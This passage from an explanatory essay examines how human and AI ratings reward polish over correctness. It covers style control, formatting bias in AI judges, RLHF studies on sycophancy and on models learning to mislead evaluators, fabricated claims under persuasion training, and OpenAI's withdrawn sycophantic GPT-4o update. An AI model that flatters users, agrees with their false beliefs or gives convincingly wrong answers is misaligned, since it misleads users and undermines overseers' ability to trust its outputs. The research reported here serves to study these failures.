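Style control removes the average effect of the features it counts, but it does not check facts. If two answers have the same length and formatting and one of them recommends a function that doesn't exist, all the style terms are zero. A voter who misses the error and prefers that answer raises the estimated strength of the model that wrote it. A confident tone could also raise a model's estimated strength if no term measures it. Style control can also remove too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, so the calculation may attribute some of the improvement to length.

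More votes would not fix this, because they tend to cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes that most voters share. A majority of the programmers who saw the incorrect assertion for `common` accepted it, and asking a thousand more would probably have produced the same result with a smaller margin of error.

### The case for counting clarity

A programmer also needs to understand an answer, so the influence of style on ratings is not always an error. Li and colleagues say of human preference that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". In one example from the Virginia Tech paper, someone had asked how to read and write the Windows registry, a database of settings, in Java. The most popular Stack Overflow answer pasted in 386 lines of code from another project with little explanation of how they worked. ChatGPT recommended a library and gave two short examples, one for reading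 and one for writing. All the researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer, and many programmers would agree.

But the answer, as printed in the paper, contains an error that the paper doesn't mention. The example for reading takes `HKEY_CURRENT_USER` from the library's `Advapi32Util` class, but the library defines that constant in `WinReg`, which the second example correctly uses. The first example therefore won't compile, and under the Purdue rule the whole answer would be incorrect. The compiler would point to the faulty line, though, and the fix takes seconds, so it is reasonable to prefer this answer even after noticing the error.

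It would be much less reasonable to prefer ChatGPT's answer about the do-while loop, where the error defeats the purpose of the answer and the compiler gives no warning. A vote records both preferences in the same way, so it can be a fair measure of which answer people would rather have but a poor measure of which is right. Evaluators who want to know both could first have experts or tests check for errors, then ask people to choose among the answers that pass. Asking the same raters a separate question about correctness is cheaper but isn't enough, because they can only report the errors they notice.

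### Whether AI judges do better

Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI models, which are faster and cheaper. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether such judges are less swayed by appearance. He took 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold type, and had two people and five models choose between them:

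| Judge | Chose the formatted version |
| --- | --- |
| Two people (average) | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Four of the five models favoured formatted text far more than the people did, while GPT-4o was close to the human average. That average is only a rough guide, because one of the two people was Soumik himself and the two agreed on just 53% of the pairs. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference for formatting in some models but did not remove it.

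This comparison can't show whether AI judges notice errors, because the paired answers had the same content. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested that in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* by asking eight models whether pieces of code were correct and then running the code. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. The rates for the programmers who judged assertions were almost the same, 74% and 51%, although the tasks were different. On Python code, GPT-4-turbo accepted 35% of the wrong functions but only 46% of the correct ones.

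GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old, and current models are much better at programming, so these rates probably understate what a current judge can do. With the right tools, an AI judge can also run the code and try unusual inputs, which few human raters have time for. But tests can be wrong too. Crupi and colleagues had to discard 26 of the 230 Java problems in their benchmark because the tests passed functions that were empty or only returned a fixed value.

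## Whether training on human ratings teaches models to sound right

ChatGPT wrote its answers before the participants in the Purdue study saw them, so it could not have been sycophantically echoing their opinions. The proposed link between sycophancy and convincing wrong answers is that training on human ratings encourages both. Raters may reward one answer because it agrees with them and another because it is tidy and sounds sure. Training a model on those ratings can strengthen both habits, whether or not the answers are right.

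The Purdue study could not test this, because the researchers had no version of ChatGPT from before RLHF to compare with the finished one. Other researchers have studied what reward models favour and how models change when developers train them on ratings.

### How polish earns reward

A reward model gives each answer a number, r. Developers commonly fit these numbers to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula behind Arena's rankings, using rewards in place of strengths:

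P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is higher by 1, for example, the probability is 73%.

Suppose that an answer earns a for being correct and b for being polished. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Raters choose a correct but plain answer over a wrong but polished one 57% of the time, which means that a − b = ln(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28. When two answers are equally correct, they choose the polished one 70% of the time, so b = ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 and a ≈ 1.13. The rewards are then:

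| Answer | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Correct and polished | 1.98 |
| Correct and plain | 1.13 |
| Wrong and polished | 0.85 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 |

These raters care more about correctness than polish, but a model can be rewarded for polish on every question and for correctness only when it can find the right answer. When it can't, polish is the only way to increase its reward, unless raters also value answers of "I don't know".

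Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealized description of what training then does:

share of an answer after training ∝ share before training × e^(β × r)

Here β is the strength of the training, meaning how far it may move the model from its original behaviour to increase reward. If the model always gets a question wrong and polishes half of its answers, training with β = 1 raises the polished share to 70%, and β = 3 raises it to 93%. On another question, where half of its answers are right and all are equally polished, β = 3 raises the share of right answers to 97%. The developer would see accuracy improve while the remaining errors became harder to spot.

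Shapira and colleagues work out that training on human ratings makes a model agree more with a user's false belief if, among the answers the model already gives, the ones that agree tend to earn more reward. A model that always corrects the user has no such answers for training to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often public reward models give higher rewards to replies that agree with a user's mistake. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. With the same reward model, choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward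 and reduced it on the rest.

### What raters and reward models preferred

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user.

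The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of that year, preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure is easy to over-read, because the sycophantic reply argued for its false claim while the correction came with no explanation. Explained corrections usually beat the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were also unusually strong, because the researchers had told a model to write them and used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

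Five crowd workers then compared each explained correction with the sycophantic reply, without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the replies weren't flattering them. Like the Purdue participants, they had to tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, and their mistakes would still have trained a reward model to favour sycophancy.

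Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

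A study from Meta largely confirms that the preference is weak, and adds that it is uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far each answer in three sets of human comparisons went along with the user:

| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
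| Chatbot Arena voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. The sources differed most on invalid claims about morality or relationships, where Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points and Community Alignment raters disfavoured it by 2. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that such people would reward agreement more than independent raters. The difference fits that conjecture, though the two sources also differ in their questions and instructions.

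### A disputed experiment on evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made the comparison that the Purdue study lacked. They asked people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. (They cite the Purdue study as evidence that people approve flawed answers for being verbose, which is more than its 12 interviews can support.)

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a Python program and could run it on their own test cases.

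| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers they approved, before → after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct, but evaluators approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With only two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the programming result. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official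 tests. Yet evaluators typically needed only one of their tests to expose a wrong program from the untrained model.

In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest official tests. This imitates a hurried evaluator, but the reward was not learned from people's ratings.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the reading result may come from faults in the setup. They found in the code that training cut each story to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model usually could not work out the right answer. The reward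 model was given the question, the options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could not check whether the answer was right.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Roughly 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the input limit. The model also had only 384 tokens for its program, which may have led it to write dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran one of Wen and colleagues' three experiments, the reading task with the reward model built on Arena votes. With the original setup, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but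 no longer fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they can't say how convincing the wrong answers were in either rerun, even though accuracy did not fall.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people short of time can't check a long text for every answer, and human judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other sources of information, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the choice. The reply also fits poorly with Wen and colleagues' own experiment, in which evaluators had the story for three minutes. A reward model that saw part of the story would have imitated those evaluators better.

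In terms of the invented example, the original reading task consisted mostly of questions the model could not answer, so it could earn reward almost only by arguing convincingly. In the repaired version, it could earn reward for correct answers, and it learned to give them. The experiment is therefore some evidence of what training can do when a model can't answer correctly, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The critics call it "clearly true" that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the paper shows how strongly this incentive affects models trained with standard RLHF.

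In two recent experiments on persuasion, the effects of training depended heavily on the reward and the training data. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. In one set of tests against stubborn listeners, fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six after 100 training steps. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured attitude change in human participants. Training a model to imitate persuasive text increased its effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on preferences produced no measurable further increase.

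### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case from a deployed product involves flattery more than technical error. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

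OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

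This could happen because correctness counted for only 0.28 more than polish in the arithmetic above. If a new signal added more than 0.28 for polish and nothing for correctness, wrong but polished answers would rank above correct but plain ones, even if the old signal didn't change.

Human judgement also failed when OpenAI tested the update before release. The company gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who had the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user data look good.

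OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. So the case does not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. But it does show that ratings can mislead a developer both when they are used to train a model and when they are used to test whether the training worked.

### Whether newer training reduces the problem

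Sycophancy has not declined steadily since then. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave users more considerations in favour of their view than against it, and that this imbalance showed no significant trend by release date since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

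Models from different developers vary widely around these averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models single messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so low rates are possible, at least on a first reply. But adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by about seven percentage points on average.

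Longer conversations are harder. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight widely used models over five messages, repeating requests and pushing back. The models tended to give in, and when told to put accuracy first, they often became cold and dismissive. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no change to training has yet been shown to fix this.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the incentive by itself. The Meta researchers asked a Claude model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When the researchers trained a small model on rules for 20 such values, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when they used opposite rules for the same values.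 They had picked values likely to cause problems, and 20 random values pushed the rate in both directions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to blaming ratings. It measured sycophancy in three open models after training on general text, then on example answers, then on preferences. Across three tests per model, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average in those four. The larger change often came earlier. On a test of social sycophancy, such as accepting a user's framing or avoiding direct advice, the models scored 41–53% after general text and 75–84% after the example answers.

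This result weakens the simple explanation that models become sycophantic only when trained on human ratings. Ratings may still contribute, because the three models learned directly from pairs of answers, without the separate reward model that RLHF uses. Example answers can also pass on preferences from earlier ratings. OpenAI says its example answers come from humans or existing models, and an existing model may already have been trained on ratings. Yang and colleagues recommend screening the data at every stage, since correcting only the ratings would leave most of the sycophancy they measured.
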